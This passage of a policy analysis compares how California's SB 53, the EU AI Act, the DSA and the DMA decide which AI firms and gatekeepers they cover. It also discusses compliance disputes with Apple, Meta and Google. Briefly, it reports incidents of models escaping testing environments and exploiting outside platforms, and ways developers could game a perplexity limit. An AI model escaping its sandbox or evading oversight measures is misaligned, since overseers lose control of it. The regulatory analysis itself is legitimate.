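The revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was in progress, keeps the heavier duties away from universities and start-ups. But revenue is a poor guide to what an AI company can afford to build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Such a company could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and still not have to write a framework. SB 53 has no alternative to its revenue test, whereas the DMA accepts either turnover or market value, which is how ByteDance came under it despite modest European sales.

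### What a compute count leaves out

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, using a very large collection of it, and then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for good results on tasks such as mathematics or programming. California's definition adds together the operations from both stages, although the two can have very different effects on what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models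 and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

Distillation is harder for a compute test to handle. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, and the small model acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. SB 53's definition counts the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention the compute used to train a separate teacher model. The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, which includes the teacher's answers. But producing those answers usually takes far less compute than training the teacher.

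A company may also start from someone else's model. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another firm adds 3 × 10^25 of its own training. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above California's threshold of 10^26. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and neither firm has used 10^26. On a literal reading, the result would be a frontier model, but neither firm would be a frontier developer. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the original compute. The second firm would therefore be a provider, since it added three-eighths, but a company can change a model substantially with less than a third.

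Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models get better results when they can work on a problem for longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move. A model's legal status stays the same whether a customer spends one dollar or a thousand on a task. The AI Act's capability criteria have the same problem, because the Commission must choose a compute limit before it can test a model against them.

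The American threshold of 10^26 training operations may miss some frontier models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A colleague of Kaplan's clarified that this count includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

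If they are, Anthropic remains a frontier developer in California because of those models. But the duty to publish a report applies to each new frontier model, so it would not cover a Claude model below the threshold, even one among the most capable in the world. Legislators did not expect this. In March 2025 Anthropic said that its then-current Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future ones would be much bigger, according to a note quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Without the developer's own records, regulators' estimates would be no better than the public's.

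The gap is likely to widen. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a mostly favourable commentary from a libertarian think tank, says that algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. If that pace continues, a fixed threshold will miss new models that match older ones on less compute, while still covering old, inefficient ones. A developer could match a 10^26 model of September 2025, when SB 53 became law, with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2027. The 6 × 10^25 model in the example above would then be more capable than the models California had in mind, but still outside the law.

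The threshold therefore needs regular updating. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature must then act for the definitions to change. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change them by rule, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. It has no such power over the DMA's turnover and user thresholds. Those fixed thresholds have suited a market that changes slowly, but for AI,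 letting the Commission amend the threshold looks better. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risk.

Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models and could burden smaller developers to the advantage of richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens the first point, since some models that advanced the frontier were less than ten times above 10^25. His concern about smaller developers is fair, but a company-size test would address it more directly than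 a high compute threshold.

### Perplexity as an alternative

Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

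log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69. Researchers also call this number pretraining loss when the model has had only pretraining.

Perplexity reflects efficiency as well as scale, because a better training method lowers the score even with the same compute. OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A compute threshold would capture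 only the part of that improvement that came from larger training runs.

Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This would be an agreement among companies, not a legal test of coverage, but a legislator could use the same score to decide which models a law covers. Most of the objections would apply to both uses.

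The most serious problem is that a perplexity score ignores everything after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. A law with a perplexity threshold would have treated the two models as roughly equal. Kaplan raised a related worry that developers who agree to limit pretraining have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

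Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's. The later pieces of a split word are easy to guess, so the average score per token falls even though the model is no better at predicting the text. An authority could fix much of this by measuring the score per character on a shared text. It would have to keep that text secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

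Developers could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from ordinary changes in training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also warn that companies under a limit would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended. They still favour the proposal because an imperfect standard can be improved and even a temporary slowdown provides extra time.

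Perplexity looks more useful as an addition to compute than as a replacement for it when deciding who is covered. A law could cover any model that crosses either threshold, so that it includes efficient developers with modest compute budgets. Neither threshold would cover a model whose ability comes from later training. To identify such models, an authority needs to test directly what they can do, which Article 51 already allows.

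### ChatGPT and the search engine category

The EU has already had to decide where one AI product belongs under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which was adopted in 2022 alongside the DMA. The DSA regulates how online services deal with illegal content and other risks to society. Its heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. This threshold doesn't require a minimum number of business users or a three-year record.

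OpenAI published a figure of about 41.3 million users for ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2025. In October 2025 it declared 120.4 million, more than two and a half times the threshold, and it later declared 159.1 million.

ChatGPT's legal category was much less clear. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. Most conversations with ChatGPT are private, and the model writes its own answers. The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and returns results in any format. That definition fits ChatGPT when it searches the web, but it fits less well when ChatGPT drafts a letter or answers from what it learned in training, and a single conversation may include all three.

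On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA, about ten months after the first declaration of user numbers above the threshold. The delay came from deciding which of the DSA's categories ChatGPT fit, because legislators wrote them before it was available to the public. The AI Act partly avoids this problem because it regulates the model whatever product it appears in. The two laws can therefore cover the same company for different reasons. OpenAI's models come under the AI Act because of the amount of compute used to develop them, and ChatGPT comes under the DSA because so many people use it to find information.

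### Models that nobody outside the company uses

A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic's chart of pretraining scores included three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. None was public in early December, and the November model's capability score was well above that of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

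It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The preamble says the duties should not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes, so long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If a model writes most of the code for a public product, a lawyer could argue that it is essential to that product, though the company could respond that staff would have written the code without it. The Act applies more clearly to a model intended for release, because the provider must notify the Commission once it knows that training will cross the Act's compute threshold.

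A market-based test suits the DMA, but a model without customers can still cause harm. Someone may steal it, it may escape its testing environment, or it may help design a more powerful successor that nobody has checked. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. A law that applies only after a model's release can miss such events.

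Under California's definition, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. The state has a channel for developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but developers need not publish a report on a model until they release it. The compute threshold applies to internal as well as public models, so a developer that kept every model below 10^26 operations would have no obligations to the state.

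The recommendations the governor published in November 2026 would go further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Testing during training would close the gap for internal models. Standards for every company would end the argument over thresholds, but they would also cover the many firms that thresholds are meant to exempt because their models pose little danger.

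### Proposals to treat AI services as gatekeepers

An AI company does not become a gatekeeper by meeting any of these tests, because a model's danger is separate from the company's power over other businesses. A small, highly capable model with few users might need close safety oversight but raise no competition concern. A chatbot that half of Europe uses to choose hotels could run on a fairly harmless model and still determine which hotels get customers.

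Those who want AI services under the DMA start from the second case. When an assistant recommends one product, the firms it leaves out may lose the sale without knowing why, much as Foundem lost its traffic. Companies that already control a phone or a search engine can also put their own assistant in front of everyone who uses it. Supporters therefore argue that authorities should act before the market settles, because Google Shopping showed how little they can restore afterwards. The DMA already lists search engines and virtual assistants as core platform services, so the Commission could regulate some chatbots without a new law, but adding generative AI as a separate category would require legislation.

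Opponents answer that the market is young and that several well-funded companies are competing hard. A rule that fixes how assistants must present their results or work with other software could freeze products that are still changing every few months. Opponents also point out that existing rules already apply when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service, as Google has done with its search results, and that competition law remains available in other cases.

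The DMA's thresholds favour the second camp for now. The presumption of gatekeeper status requires three financial years above 45 million users, and ChatGPT's search function passed that number in Europe only during 2025. If the DMA counted the same users in roughly the same way, OpenAI would not have to notify the Commission until early 2028. An earlier designation would need a market investigation, and the one for cloud services took 13 months.

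## Conduct rules for platforms, and compliance that defeats their aim

Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the DMA impose some twenty obligations on gatekeepers. Nearly all of them apply from six months after designation, without any further order.

### How the obligations work

Article 5 contains the rules that legislators thought clear enough to apply as written. For example, a gatekeeper may not force app developers to use its own payment service. Article 6 contains rules that need more detail. For example, a gatekeeper must let people change default settings easily, but the text does not describe an acceptable settings menu.

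Article 7 sets a timetable for connecting messaging services. Meta first had to let people on other services exchange one-to-one messages with WhatsApp and Messenger users. Group chats followed two years after designation, and calls are due after four years. Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched services connected to WhatsApp in November 2025.

Specification decisions can supply the missing detail for Articles 6 and 7, but normally not for Article 5, whose rules supposedly need none.

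Article 8(1) requires the gatekeeper to ensure and demonstrate compliance. Its measures must also be effective in achieving the aims of the DMA and of the particular obligation. A gatekeeper that follows the exact wording of an obligation but leaves developers as dependent on it as before has therefore not complied.

Article 13, the ban on circumvention, forbids gatekeepers to undermine their obligations, whether through contracts, commercial terms, technology or interface design, or to make people's rights unduly difficult to use. If a gatekeeper does either, the Commission can specify the measures it must take, even for obligations under Article 5.

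### The specification problem

Legislators wrote these general provisions because of the specification problem, which is that a rule's wording captures its aim imperfectly, so conduct can satisfy the words and still defeat the aim. For example, if a law requires a second exit in every block of flats, a landlord could comply by installing a door that residents can't use in a fire because it opens only with a key from the front desk.

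Legislators write a rule once, for several companies and for products that may not exist yet. Each gatekeeper then interprets it with its own product in mind, often with a lot of money at stake. Articles 8(1) and 13 help the Commission win a dispute over compliance, but only after somebody has noticed the problem and the Commission has brought a case.

Problems are easier to notice when outsiders can see the result. Under Article 6(2), a gatekeeper may not use non-public data about the businesses on its platform to compete with them, and any breach would happen inside the company. One gatekeeper told the European Commission that its lawyers check a random sample of internal data requests every week, a claim outsiders have to take on trust. The Commission's first findings of non-compliance concerned links in apps, consent screens and search results, which are all in public view.

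### Apple and the price of a link

Before March 2024, Apple took 30% of most sales of digital goods inside iPhone apps, or 15% in some cases. It did not let apps tell users that the same subscription cost less on the developer's website. Article 5(4) requires a gatekeeper to let developers, free of charge, promote offers to customers they have acquired and conclude contracts with them, whether or not they use the gatekeeper's service to do so. Lawyers call this steering. The aim is to let developers use cheaper sales channels, pass on the savings and depend less on the App Store.

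The European Commission's *Case DMA.100109* (2025), the decision against Apple, describes how Apple responded. Developers could stay on the old terms, which still banned steering, or accept new terms that allowed it under certain conditions. An app could contain one link for each EU storefront. The link had to lead to the developer's own website and open in the phone's browser, not inside the app. It could not carry any data, so customers who had already given the app their name and email address had to type them again. Every time they followed the link, a screen warned them in large bold type that Apple was "not responsible for the privacy or security" of purchases on the web.

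Under the new terms, Apple also took 17% of whatever a customer bought within seven days of following a link, or 10% from small developers and on subscriptions after the first year. If the purchase was a subscription, Apple took a share of every renewal. Developers on these terms also owed a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each user's first install in a year, after the first million.

A large app might have 17 million such installs a year and 500,000 new subscribers who each pay €10 a month, or €60 million a year in total. Under the old terms, Apple's 30% commission would come to €18 million. If every subscriber signed up through the link to the developer's website instead, the developer would owe Apple a 17% commission of €10.2 million and install fees of €8 million, or €18.2 million in total, and would still have to pay someone else to process the payments. The Commission was examining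 the install fee separately, but it noted that the fee gave developers another reason to stay on the old terms.

In April 2025 the Commission found that neither set of terms complied with Article 5(4) and fined Apple. It rejected the limits on links because the choice of sales channel belongs to the developer. It accepted that Apple may show a warning, but not after every click or in wording that frightens people off. Apple had not tested the wording on users. Tens of thousands of apps that sell physical goods already take outside payments without any such warning.

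The dispute over the 17% commission was partly about what "free of charge" modifies in the DMA. Apple argued that the phrase applies to promoting an offer but not to the contract that follows. The French and German versions are ambiguous on this point, but the Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese and several others apply the phrase to both. The strongest evidence against Apple is a note that the Council, which represents the member states, wrote in March 2022, two years before Apple introduced the fee. It explains that negotiators added the phrase because a gatekeeper could otherwise defeat the obligation by charging a commission on outside transactions.

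The preamble to the Digital Markets Act accepts that a gatekeeper may charge for first bringing a customer and a developer together, but it doesn't say how much or for how long. The Commission held that a charge on a purchase made three years after the customer installed the app cannot be payment for an "initial" acquisition. It declined to set a permissible fee, arguing that Apple had to justify whatever it chose to charge.

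In June 2025 Apple dropped most of the limits on links and divided its commission into separate charges for the initial acquisition, for store services and for its technology. The *DMA Health Check* (2026) from the Coalition for App Fairness, a lobby group for developers, says Apple still takes a commission at every point of contact between developers and users, while exempting physical goods and its own apps. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in May, said officials were still assessing Apple's revised terms. Apple's court challenge to the decision was also pending.

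In July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken the same rule in its Play store. Its press release, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), reports that Google stopped developers from freely directing customers to other sales channels, including rival app stores. Google may charge for initially acquiring a customer, but its fees were too high and lasted too long. A new fee structure had taken effect three weeks before the decision. Kirkwood reports that Google now takes 10% of steered subscriptions and 15% of steered sales in one programme for games. The Commission called the changes good progress and has yet to rule on them. A share of steered sales will be hard to reconcile with the Commission's reasoning in the Apple case unless Google stops charging it soon after the customer first installs the app.

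### Meta and the price of refusing

Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to obtain a person's consent before combining personal data from one of its designated services with data from its other services. The gatekeeper must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. The rule is meant to give people a real choice and to limit how much data a gatekeeper accumulates, because rivals cannot match that data.

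In October 2023, four months before the obligation became binding, Meta announced that Facebook and Instagram users could either consent to the combination of their data for personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription, €9.99 on the web at launch, for a version without ads. Meta now asked for consent, as the rule requires, but anyone who refused had to pay.

The Commission found a breach in April 2025 because neither option offered an equivalent service that used less personal data, and because users could not freely consent when refusing cost money. According to *The DMA's Teeth*, a Wolters Kluwer legal blog post, the Commission followed an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of national privacy regulators, even though data protection law and the DMA are separate.

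Meta's reply also rests on data protection law. In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*, Lamb (2025), a vice president in Meta's legal department, calls the decision "both incorrect and unlawful" because it ignores a Court of Justice judgment of July 2023. In that case, which also concerned Facebook, the judges said that people who refuse consent must get an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. This is Meta's best argument, because a company could reasonably build a paid option after reading those words from the EU's highest court. But the judges were interpreting the general data protection regulation, and the DMA's preamble asks for a less personalised alternative, which an ad-free version is not. Meta's challenge to the decision was pending in May 2026.

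Meta revised its offer twice. In November 2024 it added a free option with less personalised ads, so the breach covers only March to November 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). After further talks, Meta promised users a clearer choice between sharing all their data and sharing less, with more limited personalisation (European Commission (2025)). It began showing users this choice in January 2026 and kept the paid version without ads. The Commission has acknowledged the new offer but not declared it compliant, and it plans to collect evidence on how many people use each option.

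The price seems to have mattered a lot. When other gatekeepers show users consent screens under the same rule, more than 45% refuse in some cases, and up to 90% refuse certain requests.

Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, criticises the Commission for ignoring small businesses that depend on personalised advertising to find customers, and fears that many will fail without it. Their costs deserved more attention, but his prediction goes too far, because Meta can still show personalised ads to everyone who consents and less personalised ones to the rest.

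### Google and the boundary of a search engine

To comply with Article 6(5), the ban on self-preferencing, Google removed some links to Maps, Shopping and Flights from its results pages and gave comparison sites more visibility. Its compliance reports for 2025 and 2026 recorded no further changes. In July 2026, the European Commission nevertheless found (*Case DMA.100193*) that Google favoured its own services in shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games.

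PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a trade-press account of the full decision, describes the Commission's test. The Commission considers whether Google shows a service distinct from search on the results page, whether other companies offer similar services there, and whether Google treats its own service better.

For example, when someone searches for hotels in Brussels, Google may display a map with pins, a calendar, filters and up to four places to stay, some with prices. The Commission treats this display as a lodging service separate from the search engine, because it lets people compare competing offers and begin a booking, whereas a search engine finds web pages. A hotel comparison site offers something similar but cannot place its own interactive map and calendar on Google's page.

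A display can also count as a separate service because of where its information comes from. The DMA's definition of a search engine, like the DSA's, refers to searches of in principle all websites. Google builds its sports display mostly from data licensed from particular suppliers, and it writes its own solitaire game. The Commission concluded that neither is the output of a search engine.

Google argued that this misreads the definition, which allows results in any format, including direct answers. In its view, a service must be able to search all websites to count as a search engine, but that requirement does not limit what it may show. The Commission agreed that results can take any format but held that the purpose of a display depends on what people can do with it.

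Google's argument has some support in the text, but it would let the company absorb almost any service by presenting it as an answer. The Commission's reading also has a drawback. Someone who wants a football score is probably glad to see it at the top of the page, but a test based on licensed data makes that display suspect.

Google also argued that two services are similar only if users see them as alternatives. The Commission instead compared the tasks the services perform, so it did not need the market analysis that had taken years in the Google Shopping case. It added that Google does not treat a rival equally if the rival must, without justification, become Google's business partner to appear as prominently as Google's own service.

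In March 2025, sixteen months before the decision, the Commission told Google that it could either remove the extra features from its own displays or give similar services the same prominence. The decision still leaves that choice to Google and gives it 60 days to comply, which ended on 21 September 2026 if counted from the day of adoption. By July, Google was testing new displays for shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance". The Commission was still assessing shopping ads and sports results. CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which the European railway association published with other industry groups on the day of the decision, welcomed the finding but said that the central issue, how compliance would work in practice, remained unresolved.

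### A design that improved

Apple's browser choice screen went better. Because people tend to keep whatever comes with the phone, Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to let them uninstall most apps, change default settings easily and choose a browser from a list of alternatives. The Commission opened an investigation in March 2024 because it suspected that the design of Apple's first choice screen kept people from making a real choice.

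Apple then redesigned the screen and simplified the steps. It made the default apps for calls, messages, passwords and translation easier to change, and let people delete Safari and the App Store app. In April 2025 the Commission closed the case without finding a breach. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called the changes a significant improvement.

The best-known figures on the effects come from companies that gain from the rule and chose which numbers to publish. The browser company Aloha reported a 250% rise in new users and Opera a 164% rise. Both published their figures in March or April 2024, before the redesign, so the figures are evidence for having a choice screen at all, not for the new design. Mozilla reported in March 2025 that daily Firefox users on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France, which may partly reflect the better design.

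A similar change followed when the Commission objected to the steps Apple required for installing rival app stores. Epic Games, which runs one of those stores and has fought Apple in court for years, said that 65% of people who tried to install its store gave up partway. After Apple changed the steps in July 2025, the share fell to 25%.

In both cases the Commission was asking Apple to fix a process that anyone could test by going through it. Apple could improve the screens without giving up a commission on sales, which may be why it resisted less than it did over steering. But money alone does not explain the difference, because browser choice does affect Apple's income: Google pays to be Safari's default search engine. Article 6(3) also specifically requires a choice screen, so only the quality of its design was left to argue about.

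### The companies' defences

Apple blamed unclear wording, arguing that "allow" means giving permission and does not oblige it to make steering technically easy. It also argued that legislators must have meant Article 5 to be simple, since its rules apply without further detail. The Commission answered that the test under Article 8(1) is whether developers can steer customers in practice. Apple had a point about clarity, because the Commission needed about twenty pages to apply the words "free of charge", which it considered clear. The Commission also treated the novelty of the law as a mitigating factor when it fined Apple and Google. But unclear wording is a weaker excuse for Apple's failure to correct its plans, because officials discussed them with the company twice in late 2023 and Apple made no substantial changes after they objected.

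Security is a stronger defence under some rules than others. Article 6(4), which opens phones to rival app stores, lets a gatekeeper take protective measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Article 5(4) contains no such exception. Apple argued that this omission left it free to impose restrictions, but that reading would allow broader restrictions under Article 5(4) than under Article 6(4). The Commission said that any restriction would at least have to be necessary and proportionate, and that Apple had not explained why a developer's own website was safer than another site the developer had chosen. Apple's privacy argument against adding data to links was also weak, because the customer had already given that data to the same developer.

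Google complained mainly about quality. "Regulation should improve products, not make them worse," said its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, after the July decision. Some businesses that are not gatekeepers share this concern. When Google gives comparison sites more space, hotels, airlines and shops get less. Trade associations told the Commission that some retailers had lost 40 to 50% of their unpaid search traffic, and that small hospitality businesses had lost 20 to 30% of their web traffic or direct sales. These are the associations' own figures, and other causes may have contributed to the losses. But the figures suggest that a results page can be fair to comparison sites and still hurt the businesses those sites compare.

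The argument about the right to charge is the most difficult of these. The Commission does not dispute that the App Store costs money to run and brings developers customers. It says Apple may charge for other services as long as the charge is not tied to steered purchases. But a platform that loses one source of income will look for another, and a fee on every install can discourage developers as much as a commission. Barczentewicz argues that this kind of reasoning turns gatekeepers into something like public utilities with narrow permitted profits. The Commission answers that a gatekeeper can ask it to suspend an obligation that threatens the economic viability of its business in the EU.

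### What would have prevented each response

The companies' responses fall into four types. Legislators could have blocked most of them with tighter wording or an earlier burden of proof.

| Response | Examples | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| New fees | Apple's 17% commission; Google's charges on steered sales; Meta's subscription for people who refused consent | A list in the article itself of the charges a gatekeeper may make, with a time limit; for consent, an explicit right to a free alternative |
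| Added friction | Apple's single link, repeated warning and ban on pre-filled details | A rule that buying elsewhere may take no more steps than buying through the gatekeeper; a duty to test warnings on users first |
| Redefining the service | Google's claim that its hotel and shopping displays are search results | A definition based on what people can do with a display; a duty on the gatekeeper to prove that a display is part of search if rivals offer something similar |
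| Partial rollout | Apple's old terms, which stayed in use beside the new ones; its improved draft of August 2024, still not in force eight months later | A rule that every version on offer must comply by itself, and that only measures in force count |

Legislators could easily have tightened the wording on fees. They had already identified the danger and needed only to move the exception for initial acquisition from the preamble into the article, with a limit such as one payment within a set period. The rule against partial rollout would also have been simple to write. Apple argued that the Commission should judge its terms as a package, because developers who wanted to steer could choose the new ones. The Commission rejected this, partly because the new terms brought extra costs, but it had to issue a decision to settle the point.

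A rule about the number of steps would be easy to check, but it would not catch a warning that puts people off with a single sentence. A test on users works better for that. Apple could have shown its warning to one group of customers and a neutral message to another, then compared how many in each group continued.

Redefinition is harder to prevent by wording, because products change faster than legal definitions. Frontier AI developers could use it to avoid their obligations too. California requires a report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, but developers decide what to call their own versions. A company could present a much more capable model as a routine update, much as Google presents a booking tool as a search result. Requiring the developer to show that a change is minor would help more than a longer definition.

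Article 8(1) already requires gatekeepers to demonstrate compliance, yet the breaches continued for between eight and 28 months. This duty had little effect until the Commission investigated, and the companies kept their designs in place while officials gathered evidence. Four months before the rule took effect, Meta had announced that users would have to choose between consent and payment. If gatekeepers had been required to submit such designs in advance, with test results, the Commission could have objected before anyone used them.

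Advance approval would require officials to review every change and would delay useful improvements. The delay would be short for warnings and consent screens, which companies can test on users in a few weeks, but much harder to justify for a search results page that Google changes constantly.

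## Detailed instructions to a single platform

The DMA already has a procedure that resembles advance approval, although the Commission uses it for one obligation at a time. The procedure ends in a specification decision, which replaces a general phrase with instructions for a particular product. These decisions are therefore the Commission's main answer to the specification problem. By July 2026 it had adopted four, two for Apple and two for Google.

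### The procedure

The Commission opens proceedings with a decision that names the gatekeeper and the obligation. Within three months it sends the gatekeeper preliminary findings with draft measures and publishes the draft so that rivals, customers and researchers can comment. According to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), officials may rely only on comments that the gatekeeper can also read. The Commission then revises the draft and must adopt the binding version within six months of opening proceedings.

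A breach investigation looks back at what the company did and can end in a fine. If the Commission finds a breach, the gatekeeper has to work out a lawful design itself, as Google did after the self-preferencing ruling. A specification decision instead gives the gatekeeper a list of things to build and dates for building them. It carries no fine, but its measures are binding, and the Commission can fine the company later for ignoring them.

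Both procedures led to decisions on Google in July 2026. The Commission adopted two specification decisions on 16 July, less than six months after opening the proceedings, and a week later it fined Google in a breach investigation that had taken 28 months. This comparison makes specification look somewhat faster than it was, because officials had first told Google in December 2023 that its plan for sharing search data needed improvement.

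### Apple's connected devices

The two Apple decisions date from 19 March 2025 and concern Article 6(7), which requires gatekeepers to open operating-system features to other companies' products, free of charge and on the same terms as the gatekeeper's own. One decision covers nine iPhone features for connected devices such as watches, headphones and televisions. For example, Apple must let another company's watch display iPhone notifications and let other companies' earbuds pair with the phone when held close to it. The other decision covers requests for further features, and requires Apple to give developers technical documentation, keep them informed and answer within set periods.

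Apple objected that it would have to give its inventions to competitors for free, and that users would be less safe. It said companies had already asked for the content of people's notifications and for the full list of Wi-Fi networks a phone had joined, which can reveal where someone works or sees a doctor.

The Commission gave a strict answer. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary that quotes the decision, explains that Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper protect only the integrity of its system. Legislators considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as further grounds for restrictions. The Commission also held that a gatekeeper may not turn a company away for being untrustworthy in the gatekeeper's view, since nobody outside the gatekeeper can verify that judgement. The decision follows the legislative history, but it leaves the protection of people's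 notifications to consent screens and general privacy law.

At the end of May 2025, Apple asked the General Court to annul the specification decisions. That case was still open in July 2026, when the same court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation. In *European Court*, a post for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Budington (2026) presented the July ruling as confirmation that Apple cannot avoid its interoperability duties. Those duties do bind Apple for now, but the judges did not decide whether Article 6(7) is valid. They left that question to a challenge against a decision that applies the article, as the specification decisions do.

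The decisions have led to some working features. In 2025 Apple added support for Wi-Fi Aware, an open standard for direct connections between devices, and that November Google's Pixel phones began exchanging files with iPhones through AirDrop. Apple also started testing notifications on other companies' watches in the EU. But instead of sharing the iPhone's ability to pass its saved Wi-Fi networks to an Apple Watch, Apple switched it off for EU users. A gatekeeper can also satisfy a duty of equal access by removing a feature from its own products.

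### Android and rival AI assistants

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone. Google's assistant, Gemini, can respond to a spoken phrase, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks inside other apps, and until now Google has kept most of these abilities on Android for itself. The first decision of 16 July requires Google to open them to other companies' AI services, free of charge and on phones from every manufacturer.

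The decision contains 11 features, all listed in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026). *Keeping the Gate* counts 12, and Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* counted nine in the April draft.

| Feature | What a rival assistant can do with it | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over the current app and see what is on the screen | No |
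| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even when the screen is off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone, in one place | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use the live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
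| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's models on the phone | Use them with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Its own models on the phone | Install and run them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

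The April draft had 13 headings. The two since dropped, suggestions that appear without a request and integration with Google's own services, are largely covered under other headings. Unprompted suggestions are now part of context-aware intelligence, and access to Gmail, Maps and other Google apps is part of structured integration. The move matters because Google may require certification for both.

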